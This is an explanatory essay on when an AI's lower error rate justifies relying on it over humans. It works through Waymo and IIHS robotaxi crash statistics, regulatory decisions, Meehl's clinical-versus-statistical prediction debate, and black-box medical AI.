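# When lower error rates justify trusting an AI over a human at a specific task

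## What does it mean to trust an AI with one task?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some work that only people used to do. Some drive taxis with nobody at the wheel, others look for signs of cancer in medical scans, and engineers are trying to build robots that can carry out parts of an operation by themselves. People who defend these systems usually make the comparative argument, which is that an AI makes fewer errors than humans at a specific task, so people should trust it with that task. Written out in full, the argument has seven premises, any of which can fail, although the short version sounds almost obvious.

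A passenger late at night can order either a driverless taxi or one with a driver. An official has to decide whether a company may run a thousand of the driverless cars. Both may be looking at the same figure. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the American market, claims 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers.

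Suppose, using invented numbers, that the driverless fleet has two injury crashes for every million miles it drives, and the city's human drivers have four. On a five-mile ride, the passenger's chance of an injury crash falls from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100,000 if she goes driverless. Both chances are tiny, so she could reasonably choose based on price, or on whether she wants someone to help with her suitcase. But a thousand cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year cover 50 million miles, so for the official, the same rates mean 100 injury crashes a year instead of 200.

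The passenger is also comparing the car with the particular driver who would turn up. If he is sober and has driven a taxi for twenty years, he is probably safer than the average driver on whom the figure of four is based. She is choosing only for herself, while the official is choosing for pedestrians, cyclists and road crews who did not order a taxi, and can attach conditions that a passenger could not. Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) lists the conditions that the state set for three companies in August 2026. Tesla may run up to 5,000 cars in its first twelve months, and Waymo and Aviari up to 1,000 each, all within Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. The companies must carry insurance, report crashes and give emergency crews a contact who is available day and night. They also need the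 regulator's approval before they change where or how the cars drive.

In California, the state had good reason to keep Waymo's fleet off freeways in the same week that a passenger going three miles across town had little new reason to refuse a ride. In August 2026, a state regulator had let Waymo expand in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego, according to Sinkewicz's *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (2026). Three months later, another state agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), barred the company from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Three of its taxis had driven into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo had already stopped its freeway rides in May because of construction sites and resumed them in July, according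 to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Waymo reported no collision or injury in the construction-zone incidents, so a crash rate would not include them. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also noted that Waymo's cars are relatively safe and cause few significant injuries. Rides on ordinary streets continued.

### Reliance and trust

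Most philosophers would think either of these people claimed too much if they accepted the figure and then said "I trust it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains that most philosophers treat trust as a kind of reliance with something added. Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by how people react to failure. Someone who trusted can feel betrayed, while someone who merely relied can only be disappointed, as with an alarm clock that doesn't ring.

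Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, describes a burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday and relies on her to do it again next week. He doesn't trust her, at least not as a patient with chronic pain trusts the doctor who has looked after him for fifteen years. The doctor has taken on an obligation, and the patient can blame her if she neglects it. If an AI misses a diagnosis, blaming the AI makes no sense, so people blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Hatherley concludes that AI can be reliable but never trustworthy. Philosophers still dispute this. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports that some call talk of trusting a machine a category mistake, while *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) deliberately uses the word "trust" in a broader sense.

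From here on, "trust" means justified reliance unless otherwise noted. A passenger relies on a car by acting on the assumption that it will drive properly, for instance by getting in and reading a book. The reliance is justified if good evidence supports that assumption. Reports of past performance can be such evidence (*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, 2025). Reliance can be justified by excellent evidence and still end in a crash, and a passenger who picks a safe car on a whim can get home without having had any justification.

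*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats trust as a user's attitude and reliance as what the user does, such as accepting or rejecting advice. A survey in which riders report feeling comfortable measures their attitude, but it doesn't show whether they should get in.

Trust usually takes the form "A trusts B to do X", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and few people trust anyone with everything. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) applies this form to machines. In its account, a person trusts an AI to keep a particular "contract", which is a stated thing the system should do, and the trust is warranted when the AI's trustworthiness on that contract causes it. So a person can consistently trust a self-driving car to keep clear of cyclists but not to find its way through roadworks.

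### The terms of the comparison

How easily anyone can specify the task they are trusting an AI with depends on the type of system. Narrow AI is a system that its makers built, and some authority approved, for one bounded task, such as driving in mapped cities or reading mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), so the task is already specified. General-purpose AI is a system that people can use for an open-ended range of tasks, so the user specifies the task and may change it every few minutes. The main examples are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and respond to whatever a user types, and agents built on them, which can also take actions such as running programs.

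An error rate is the number of errors of a stated kind divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which those errors could occur, such as miles driven, patients screened or operations performed. A count that ignores exposure can mislead. According to the Los Angeles Times, accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, while the number per million miles was falling. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks studies that adjust for exposure above incident reports for this reason. It adds that rates per mile may still not be comparable, because the miles may come from different places, types of road and driving conditions.

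The human benchmark is the human error rate with which the AI is compared, for a stated population and set of conditions. Robert (2019), in *Are Automated Vehicles Safer than Manually Driven Cars?*, cites one accident per 165,000 miles, or about ten years of driving, for the average American driver. This benchmark is very broad, since it mixes country roads with city centres and drunk drivers with sober ones. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, advise using a rate that fits the conditions in which the automated car will drive rather than a general national figure, and they mention unimpaired drivers as another possible comparison.

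Those conditions are called the operational design domain, which is the set of places, road types, weather and other circumstances in which a driving system is designed and authorised to work. Defining the domain is easier than keeping a car inside it. In November 2026 Waymo changed its domain so that its cars would meet fewer freeway closures. Three days later, three of its cars drove through lanes that road crews had coned off, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). The company then recalled about 4,500 cars.

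### Who is driving, and who is operating

We also need to know whose errors an error rate counts. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sorts driving automation into six levels by how the system and the person divide the work.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives and monitors |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives and monitors |
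| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Drives and monitors |
| 3 | Drives | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives, within limited service areas | Rides |
| 5 | Drives, on all roads and in all conditions | Rides |

Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance. The car may hold its lane and speed, but the person in the driver's seat is fully responsible for driving and has to watch the road the whole time. In driverless operation, which Waymo calls rider-only, no human is at the wheel or supervising from inside the car. Waymo's taxis work at level 4, though Infobae notes that remote staff still help when a car meets a situation it can't resolve.

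*Driving Automation Definitions* stresses that the levels describe features of a car, not the car itself, because a feature may be switched off or unavailable. The same vehicle can be at level 2 on the motorway and level 0 in a car park. The paper treats a developer's statement of a level and an operational design domain as a promise to the public about what the feature can do.

Crash statistics can mislead when they combine different levels of vehicle automation. Robert placed Tesla's Autopilot, which had been involved in many deadly crashes by 2019, somewhere between levels 2 and 3, and asked whether its accidents belonged in the record of automated vehicles. He expected that including all the other cars at those levels would almost certainly improve the record. It would also change what the record measures, because human supervisors prevent some of those cars' crashes. A supervised car's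 crash rate is therefore poor evidence of how safe it would be without a human driver.

In surgery, too, the word "robot" covers both tools that a person controls and machines that would act on their own. With a remotely operated system such as the da Vinci, a surgeon decides where to cut and moves controls at a console, and instruments inside the patient copy the movements. An autonomous surgical robot would decide where to cut itself, using camera images and other measurements. A low complication rate for remotely operated surgery is therefore evidence about surgeons using a good tool and doesn't support letting a machine operate alone.

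### The seven premises

With these terms in place, the comparative argument runs as follows.

1. The task is bounded. Someone can state beforehand what the AI will do and under which conditions.
2. One definition of error, and one way of counting, applies to both the AI and the humans.
3. The human benchmark is the right one for the decision at hand.
4. The data suffice. There is enough exposure to make luck a poor explanation of the difference.
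5. Future use resembles past use.
6. The AI's errors are not worse than human errors in kind or in distribution, meaning what sort of harm they do and whom they hurt.
7. No third arrangement, such as the AI and a human working together, does better.

Therefore people should trust the AI with the task.

Premises 1 to 5 determine whether the AI will err less often in its intended use. Premise 4 is easy to underrate. Google claimed in 2012 that its automated cars had driven more than 300,000 miles without an accident. At the rate Robert cites, an average driver would expect fewer than two accidents over that distance, so Google's record is weak evidence that the cars err less often than people. On premise 5, Koopman and Wagner warn of test campaigns that stick to "easy" miles or in which the developer changes the software partway through.

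Someone could accept all five and still reject the conclusion, because a lower total may hide a worse pattern of harm or a better alternative. Infobae reports that American road workers' associations object to driverless cars near maintenance crews, because crews often avoid accidents by making eye contact with drivers. This objection falls under premise 6, and an average over all crashes doesn't answer it. If a premise fails, the comparison alone can't justify relying on the AI, though the failure doesn't prove the AI dangerous.

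### One error rate, carried through

The owner of the invented fleet advertises 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, 70 percent fewer than the 5 for human drivers. That is a better result than two crashes against four. The fleet's rate is based on 30 crashes in 20 million miles.

Premise 1 holds because all those miles were taxi rides on city streets, which is what the company wants a permit for. The company would have no evidence for freeways. Premise 2 needs correcting because the company left out ten crashes in which another car rear-ended a taxi, while the human figure includes such crashes. Including them brings the total to 40 crashes, or 2 per million miles, and reduces the advantage to 60 percent.

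The human figure of 5 is a national average. On the same streets at the same hours, human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, and the city's professional taxi drivers have 2.5. Premises 3 and 4 therefore both depend on whom the fleet would replace. Forty crashes are few enough for chance to matter, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the fleet's true rate runs from about 1.4 to 2.7. That range is entirely below 4 but includes 2.5, so the company hasn't shown that its cars have a lower rate than taxi drivers. Suppose the official compares the fleet with the city's drivers in general, because most passengers would otherwise have driven themselves.

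Only a tenth of the fleet's miles were in rain, but 8 of its 40 crashes happened there. That is 4 crashes per million miles in the wet and about 1.8 in the dry, compared with 5 and 3.9 for human drivers. If 40 percent of next year's miles are wet, the fleet's rate will rise to about 2.7 and the human rate to about 4.3. The fleet's rate would then be 39 percent lower than the human rate instead of 50 percent lower, even if neither the cars nor the drivers changed. The fleet's wet-weather rate is also uncertain because it rests on only eight crashes. Premise 5 therefore holds only in part.

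Over 50 million miles, those rates give about 133 injury crashes for the fleet and 217 for human drivers. Suppose 60 of the fleet's crashes injure a pedestrian, compared with 40 of the human drivers' crashes. The fleet would then have over 80 fewer injury crashes in total, but 50% more that injure pedestrians. This is a risk transfer, a change that lowers total harm but raises it for an identifiable group, and premise 6 fails unless someone can give pedestrians a justification for it.

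Finally, suppose human drivers with automatic braking would have 2.2 injury crashes per million miles in the same wet year, or 110 crashes over the same distance, 25 of them involving pedestrians. The driverless fleet still does better than unaided drivers but worse than drivers with automatic braking, so premise 7 fails.

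## Why should a lower error rate be a reason to trust at all?

The seven premises assume that making fewer errors is a reason to rely on a machine, even if nobody can inspect how it works and it doesn't care what happens to its passengers or patients. Psychologists were already arguing about this in the 1950s, when the "machine" was usually an equation that a clerk could work out by hand.

### Formulas against experts

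The American psychologist Paul Meehl intensified the dispute with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a parole board wants to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, using a file with his age, criminal record and test scores. With the clinical method, an expert reads the file, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and forms a judgement. With the statistical method, also called mechanical or actuarial, someone puts the same facts into a fixed rule, such as an equation that gives each fact a weight. Anyone who applies the rule gets the same answer. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* treats these as two ways of combining data. An expert may well have gathered the facts by interviewing the prisoner, but the dispute is only about how to turn those facts into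 a prediction.

About 20 studies had compared the two methods by the time the book came out. The statistical method did at least as well as the experts in every one, according to Grove and Meehl.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about human health and behaviour with those of a mechanical rule. The rules were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were substantially better in only 6 to 16 percent. The pattern held across different tasks and levels of experience. The experts did relatively worse when the data included an interview, although one might expect human insight to help most there.

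A formula is often as accurate as an expert, sometimes more accurate and rarely less. In a 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl made the stronger claim that clinicians did better in no more than 5 percent of the studies. Even equal accuracy may be good enough for a parole board, since an equation is cheap and gives the same answer for two prisoners with identical files.

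Consistency is probably part of the explanation, because experts get tired and may weigh the same fact differently from one day to the next. In a 1989 review in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl described a study in which 29 judges used personality-test scores to decide whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. The judges were right 62 percent of the time on average, and the best of them 67 percent. A rule that added three of the scores and subtracted two others was right 70 percent of the time.

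In that test, the judges and the rule worked from the same scores, but comparisons with modern AI don't always give the humans all the information they would normally have. *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (Bjerring and Busch, 2020) describes a 2018 test by De Fauw and colleagues of an AI that recommended whether to refer patients with eye disease. Its error rate was 5.5 percent, against 6.7 and 6.8 percent for the two best retina specialists. But the differences between the AI and the clinicians shrank considerably when the clinicians could also see the patients' histories and notes, as they ordinarily would.

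### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that an expert sometimes knows better. He imagined an equation that uses a professor's age, academic subject and personality to estimate a 90 percent chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with 90 percent, because a broken leg almost rules out the trip. The equation may still be a good one, since broken legs are too rare for its makers to have included them.

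Letting experts overrule a formula when they spot a decisive fact it leaves out tends to add errors, because they think they spot one too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported that judges who saw a formula's answer and could depart from it generally did worse than if they had always followed it.

The more accurate a formula is, the harder it is to improve on its answers by overruling it. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80 of 100 cases, and an expert reverses 20 of its answers. If she chooses those 20 no better than chance, she will, on average, spoil 16 right answers and fix 4 wrong ones, leaving 68 right. To break even, she must pick cases in which the formula is wrong half the time, although it is wrong only a fifth of the time overall. If the formula were right 95 percent of the time, she would still need cases in which it is wrong half the time, which is ten times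 its overall error rate.

This is a good argument against acting on hunches, but it doesn't apply to real broken-leg cases. A radiologist who notices that a scan belongs to a different patient should ignore the AI's reading of it, and a remote worker who sees that the road is under water should stop the car. Someone else could check either fact in a few seconds, which isn't true of a feeling that this patient is somehow different.

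### Does anyone need to know how it works?

Many of the formulas in these older studies were short enough to check by hand. Modern deep learning systems are too large for that, because they adjust a huge number of internal weights until their outputs fit a set of examples. The designers know how they trained such a system, but neither they nor a doctor can follow how it gets from a scan to a diagnosis, so people call it a black box.

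The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that explanation matters less in medicine than it seems to. If the goal is trust, he says in a line quoted by Hatherley, a system's accuracy "relative to viable alternatives must be a central concern". Engineers understand the relevant causes well enough to explain why a bridge will stand, but doctors rarely understand that much. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilizes moods. Doctors have also been misled by persuasive theories. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, and only clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that careful testing should count for more than explanation, and that a blanket preference for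 simpler models can lead to deaths if those models are less accurate.

Explanations of a black box may give little reason to trust it, as Durán and Jongsma argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). Suppose a second program produces a heat map showing which parts of a mole led the AI to classify it as melanoma. The doctor then has to trust that the heat map reflects what happened inside the AI, and the second program may be just as opaque. Durán and Jongsma would rather look for evidence outside the system. On their view, called computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing an output if a reliable process produced it. Signs of reliability include tests against known results, checks that the system copes with small changes, its history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

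A pneumonia case is harder to reconcile with this view. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described how a model could learn from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true in the records, because doctors had typically sent the asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have discharged people who badly needed treatment. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could inspect and correct.

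London replies that the ratings were right about who dies under standard care, and that the remedy is to test a system on the exact decision it will be used for. The remedy is sound but may be hard to carry out safely. More records from the same hospitals would have contained the same pattern and only confirmed the model's accuracy, and a trial in which doctors followed the ratings would have put patients at risk. Inspecting the model was a much safer way to find the problem, so even someone who cares only about accuracy has a reason to want a model they can inspect. Doctors might also misread or ignore an output they can't make sense of, in which case a slightly less accurate system that they understand could do patients more good.

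Durán and Jongsma don't think that reliability settles what a doctor should do. For example, an AI may reliably detect a slow-growing cancer in an 88-year-old man who may reasonably prefer to leave it untreated. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of the argument compelling, but they also emphasise that having good grounds to believe a result is different from having good grounds to act on it. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma say one of their critics' most common worries is that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for trust.

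### Is a doctor obliged to defer?

Bjerring and Busch think a doctor would have a duty to follow a better-performing AI. A family doctor who is unsure about a brain scan should adopt a specialist's reading, because the specialist knows more and is right more often. If an AI outperforms the specialist in the same ways, the specialist should defer to the AI for the same reason. This duty holds only if nothing outweighs it. Bjerring and Busch mention that doctors may have practical know-how that nobody can put into software, and that patients may have a right to refuse diagnosis by AI.

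Their argument assumes a future AI that is more accurate, more reliable and better informed than any human practitioner, which they acknowledge is generous. This assumption rules out most broken legs, because the AI would already know nearly everything the doctor knows. Making fewer errors on scans doesn't show that an AI meets this standard. If the doctor has talked to the patient and the AI has only seen the scan, she should give its reading a lot of weight, but she doesn't have to adopt it as her diagnosis. A junior doctor who knows little beyond what is on the scan has less reason to disagree with it.

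Bjerring and Busch mainly argue that this duty would conflict with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and decide together. A doctor who defers to a black box can't tell the patient why it recommends surgery over drugs. London would say that ordinary medicine is opaque too. Bjerring and Busch answer that the two kinds of opacity differ in many cases. For example, a psychiatrist can't fully explain how lithium works, but she can say why she chose it for this patient and what would make her stop.

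### What a good record leaves out

Hatherley's objection to trusting AI rests partly on motives, so a lower error rate doesn't resolve it. For Annette Baier, trusting someone means relying on their good will towards you and not only on their habits. Russell Hardin says that I trust you if I believe you take my interests into account because they are mine. He wrote that he would not trust a "fully programmed automaton" in the usual sense, even one that tried to serve his interests, though he might come to rely on it heavily. An AI has no motives, so it can't be trusted in either Baier's or Hardin's sense.

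Hatherley also gives a practical reason to care about this. Patients who trust their doctor are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and keep to a treatment. If they came to see the doctor as only passing on a machine's conclusions, their health could get worse even as diagnoses improved. That might happen, but hospitals can check whether it does, and a doctor could use an accurate AI without only passing on its conclusions.

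*Medical AI* (2024) argues against Hatherley that an AI can be trustworthy on at least one account of trust between agents. According to *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Philip Nickel suggests that trusting a medical AI means giving it "discretionary authority" over questions such as diagnosis, while Andrea Ferrario and colleagues start from "simple trust", an unreflective willingness to rely on something. These accounts make it reasonable to use the word "trust", but the AI still has no good will. A patient who valued good will in her doctor therefore loses something, though a passenger who only wants to get home may not miss it.

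People may also be owed reasons. A patient whose doctor recommends removing a breast can reasonably ask why, partly because she has to decide and partly because the answer might reveal a mistake. One reply is that a human's reasons may be less informative than they sound, because people often make up explanations for their decisions afterwards. Another is that the doctor can point to the system's track record, for example that it finds more cancers than radiologists do, with fewer false alarms, in patients like her. That could satisfy a patient who is free to say no. It is a poor answer to a prisoner who wants to know why he in particular was refused parole, because he can't challenge a track record as he could a mistaken claim about his past.

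Someone also has to take responsibility when an error harms someone. A low error rate doesn't help a patient whose tumour the AI missed if the designers, the doctor and the hospital all blame each other. However, lawmakers can decide in advance who is responsible, and Nevada has taken a step towards this by requiring robotaxi companies to carry insurance. An insurance payment isn't an admission of fault, but people hurt by human drivers often have to settle for a payment alone too.

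### An average and one patient

Even a patient who only wants the most accurate diagnosis has to decide which error rate to use, because an error rate is an average over a group of people. A woman who is over 60, diabetic and a former smoker belongs to several groups, and the AI may have a different error rate for each. Choosing among them is called the reference class problem.

Suppose that doctors and an AI each read eye scans from the same 10,000 patients, with these invented results.

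| Patients | Number | Doctors' errors | AI's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No eye surgery | 9,000 | 720 (8%) | 450 (5%) |
| Eye surgery over a year ago | 800 | 72 (9%) | 64 (8%) |
| Eye surgery in the past year | 200 | 18 (9%) | 76 (38%) |
| All | 10,000 | 810 (8.1%) | 590 (5.9%) |

The AI makes 27 percent fewer errors than the doctors across all patients, so a woman who had eye surgery ten years ago should prefer the AI if she goes by that figure. But among the 1,000 people who have had eye surgery, the AI makes 140 errors and the doctors make 90, so she should prefer a doctor. Among only those whose surgery was over a year ago, the AI is slightly better again. All these figures are correct, and her choice depends on how finely she divides the patients.

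Meehl argued that group figures can be applied to individual cases, which some people deny because of cases like this one. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, singles out his defence as one that nobody has significantly improved on. Dawes, Faust and Meehl pointed out that someone forced to play Russian roulette just once would still care whether the gun held one bullet or five. The woman should generally use the narrowest group that plausibly matters and for which there is enough data. If she also takes account of her age, her diabetes and the make of the scanner, she may be left with three patients and no useful rate. A passenger has the same difficulty finding a rate for tonight's trip, on this road and in this rain.

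The hospital has an easier decision than the patient. It can send everyone with recent eye surgery to a doctor and let the AI read the other scans, which reduces the total to 532 errors, fewer than the AI or the doctors would make alone. In effect, the hospital has written a broken-leg exception into its rule. This is safer than letting each doctor decide which patients are exceptions, because the hospital has evidence from 200 patients that the AI does badly with this group.

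### Tasks without an agreed error

Further tests or the course of the disease can usually show who was wrong about an eye scan. Sentencing often has no comparable check. Suppose a judge gives a burglar three years in prison and an AI recommends one. Someone who thinks that punishment should fit the crime may side with the judge, while someone who mainly wants to stop the burglar from reoffending may side with the AI. They could still disagree even if they knew everything that would happen to him afterwards.

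Developers can get around this by choosing something measurable, such as whether the police arrest the person again. That gives an error rate for predicting arrests, not for sentencing. It leaves out crimes that the police never solve. It also can't show whether a judge was wrong to lock someone up, since nobody sees what that person would have done if free. Durán and Jongsma call COMPAS, a system for estimating the risk that defendants will reoffend, highly accurate, but they cite studies in which it had a bad influence on judges' decisions. However accurate the estimate is, a judge still has to decide how much the risk of reoffending should affect the sentence.

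Hiring has a similar problem. A company might count it as an error to hire someone who leaves within a year, or to turn away someone who would have done well. It usually can't count the second kind of error, because it never employed the people it turned away. The company could instead check how often the AI agrees with its managers. But that treats the managers' decisions as correct, so the AI could never be shown to make fewer errors than they do.

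In these cases premise 2, the shared definition of error, fails, so the comparative argument doesn't apply. It can still apply to smaller parts of the same job. For example, there is a right answer to how many days a prisoner has already served, so a court could fairly compare an AI's calculations with its clerks'.

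## Do driverless cars crash less than human drivers?

Driving suits the comparative argument better than sentencing, because people agree that a crash in which someone gets hurt is a bad outcome. Waymo's cars have far fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers on city streets, according to the company's figures and an independent study. The size of the advantage depends a good deal on how researchers count the human crashes. Nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors, because they don't publish how many miles their cars drive without a human.

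### How Waymo builds its comparison

Waymo's side of the comparison starts with the crash reports that NHTSA has required from companies since 2021. Companies must report crashes involving automated cars, including every crash in which someone claims an injury or an airbag inflates. Waymo counts crashes with nobody at the wheel, regardless of fault, so a taxi rear-ended at a red light counts as much as one that runs into somebody. It leaves out taxis that were legally parked or that nothing touched, because police records of human crashes don't count such vehicles either. For the most serious crashes, it also requests the police report and checks whether an officer recorded anyone as killed or incapacitated.

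Waymo calculates the human crash rate by dividing the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes by official estimates of the miles driven in the same counties. It then has to account for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Estimating the total therefore requires dividing the police count by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent.

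Without this correction, the human rate in Waymo's latest results would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 percent. That would understate Waymo's advantage, because its count would still include minor injuries that a human driver might never have reported. But the 32 percent is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges it may not fit every city. The company doesn't correct the human figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

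Some parts of a city are also more dangerous than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 downtown. If they drive three quarters of their miles in the suburbs, their average is 3. A taxi company whose cars drive half their miles downtown should compare them with a human rate of 4, which is what human drivers would average if they split their miles the same way. Waymo makes this adjustment using areas of about half a square mile. Waymo (2025) reported that the adjustment raised the human rates by 18 to 29 percent in data through July 2024.

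Waymo can't adjust its crash comparison for the time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages. People crash more often late at night, so if Waymo's taxis do a larger share of their driving then than human drivers do, the company's real advantage is larger than the comparison shows.

Finally, Waymo excludes freeway driving from both its own data and the human data because its cars have driven relatively few freeway miles. Its results therefore provide no evidence about the freeway driving that California's DMV stopped.

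The human and driverless crash rates also have to use the same unit, as an example from Waymo shows. Two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, but it is also 1 crashed vehicle per 100 miles because both cars crashed. Now a driverless car covers 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet, so the fleet has 1 crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing this with the human figure of 0.5 would make the driverless car look twice as dangerous, although the two human drivers also crashed once each in 100 miles.

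This mistake is easy to make because official statistics often list only the number of crashes. American drivers had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, or 1.9 per million miles. Those crashes involved about 10.5 million vehicles, or 3.3 per million miles.

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports a calculation with a similar problem. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, compared Waymo's two fatal crashes in 127 million miles with one death per 80 million miles for American drivers. The national figure counts the miles driven by every vehicle in a crash, while the Waymo figure counts only Waymo's miles, even when other vehicles were involved. Two fatal crashes are also too few to show which is safer.

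### The results through June 2026

The latest results on Waymo's website as of late November 2026 cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June. Waymo's cars had 0.01 crashes involving a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. That is 3 crashes, instead of the 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. For crashes with any reported injury, the rate was 0.67 for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, or about 183 crashes instead of 1,024.

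The results have been steady as the service has grown. Waymo reported 92 percent fewer serious-injury crashes when its cars had driven about 170 million miles, and 94 percent fewer through March 2026. The latest figure is 95 percent.

Waymo also divides its injury crashes by type. The main groups are below.

| Crashes with any injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
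| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are all safer around Waymo's taxis, unlike the pedestrians in the invented city, who were worse off while everyone else was safer. Waymo's smallest advantage is in front-to-rear crashes, which make up almost half of its injury crashes. The table doesn't show how often the taxi ran into the other car rather than being hit by it, but other researchers have looked at this.

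### An independent count

Waymo's own researchers designed this method, so a similar result from other people using a different method is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, provides one. Waymo's method adds the human crashes that the police never hear about, whereas Teoh and colleagues removed the driverless crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported.

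The researchers began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 separate incidents. They then discarded about a quarter of these, for example because a person had been driving or because a parking gate had come down on the car. That left 736 crashes.

For each of these, the researchers read the company's written account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes if an airbag had inflated, and usually no if someone had complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the cases where no two did. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo with nobody at the wheel.

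Over about 50 million driverless miles, this gave Waymo 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, nearly the same reduction as in Waymo's own results. This agreement is reassuring because injury crash rates are more than twice as high under Waymo's method, for both its own cars and human drivers.

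Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective. They checked their answers against the federal reports, which showed signs of police involvement in 68 percent of the crashes they had marked yes, 42 percent of the maybes and 16 percent of the noes. They concluded that they had probably counted too many crashes rather than too few.

It is less clear than that, because 16 percent of the 577 noes is about 92 crashes. Adding the other two groups gives about 180 crashes with some police involvement, more than the 159 the researchers counted. The police may have come to some of these crashes only because the car was driverless. Even if the researchers missed one Waymo crash for every one they counted, Waymo's rate would still be 37 percent below the human rate.

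The study is too small to confirm Waymo's figures for each group of road users. It includes only one Waymo crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Waymo's rate of cyclist crashes was 19 percent above the human rate, but it would have been below the human rate with one fewer crash.

### Why San Francisco looks so different

The results also vary between cities. The table gives crashes per million miles, with Waymo's rate first and the human rate second.

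| City | Any injury, Waymo's method | Any injury, IIHS | All reportable crashes, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 and 1.95 (−71%) | 0.25 and 1.33 (−81%) | 1.10 and 4.63 (−76%) |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 and 2.49 (−65%) | 0.39 and 1.73 (−77%) | 1.16 and 4.01 (−71%) |
| San Francisco | 0.67 and 6.71 (−90%) | 0.31 and 1.27 (−76%) | 1.56 and 2.40 (−35%) |
| Austin | 0.52 and 3.25 (−84%) | 0 and 1.42 (−100%) | 3.60 and 3.48 (+3%) |

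The Austin result means little, because Waymo had only two reportable crashes there in about half a million miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the difference as 4 percent instead of 3. The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss, because Waymo had 25 crashes there in 16 million miles. Waymo's advantage is 90 percent by its own method and 35 percent in the IIHS headline figure.

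Much of this gap exists because the two figures cover different types of crashes. Waymo's 90 percent is for injury crashes, while the 35 percent also includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's advantage using the IIHS rates is 76 percent in San Francisco. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, its advantage is larger using the IIHS rates than using Waymo's own method.

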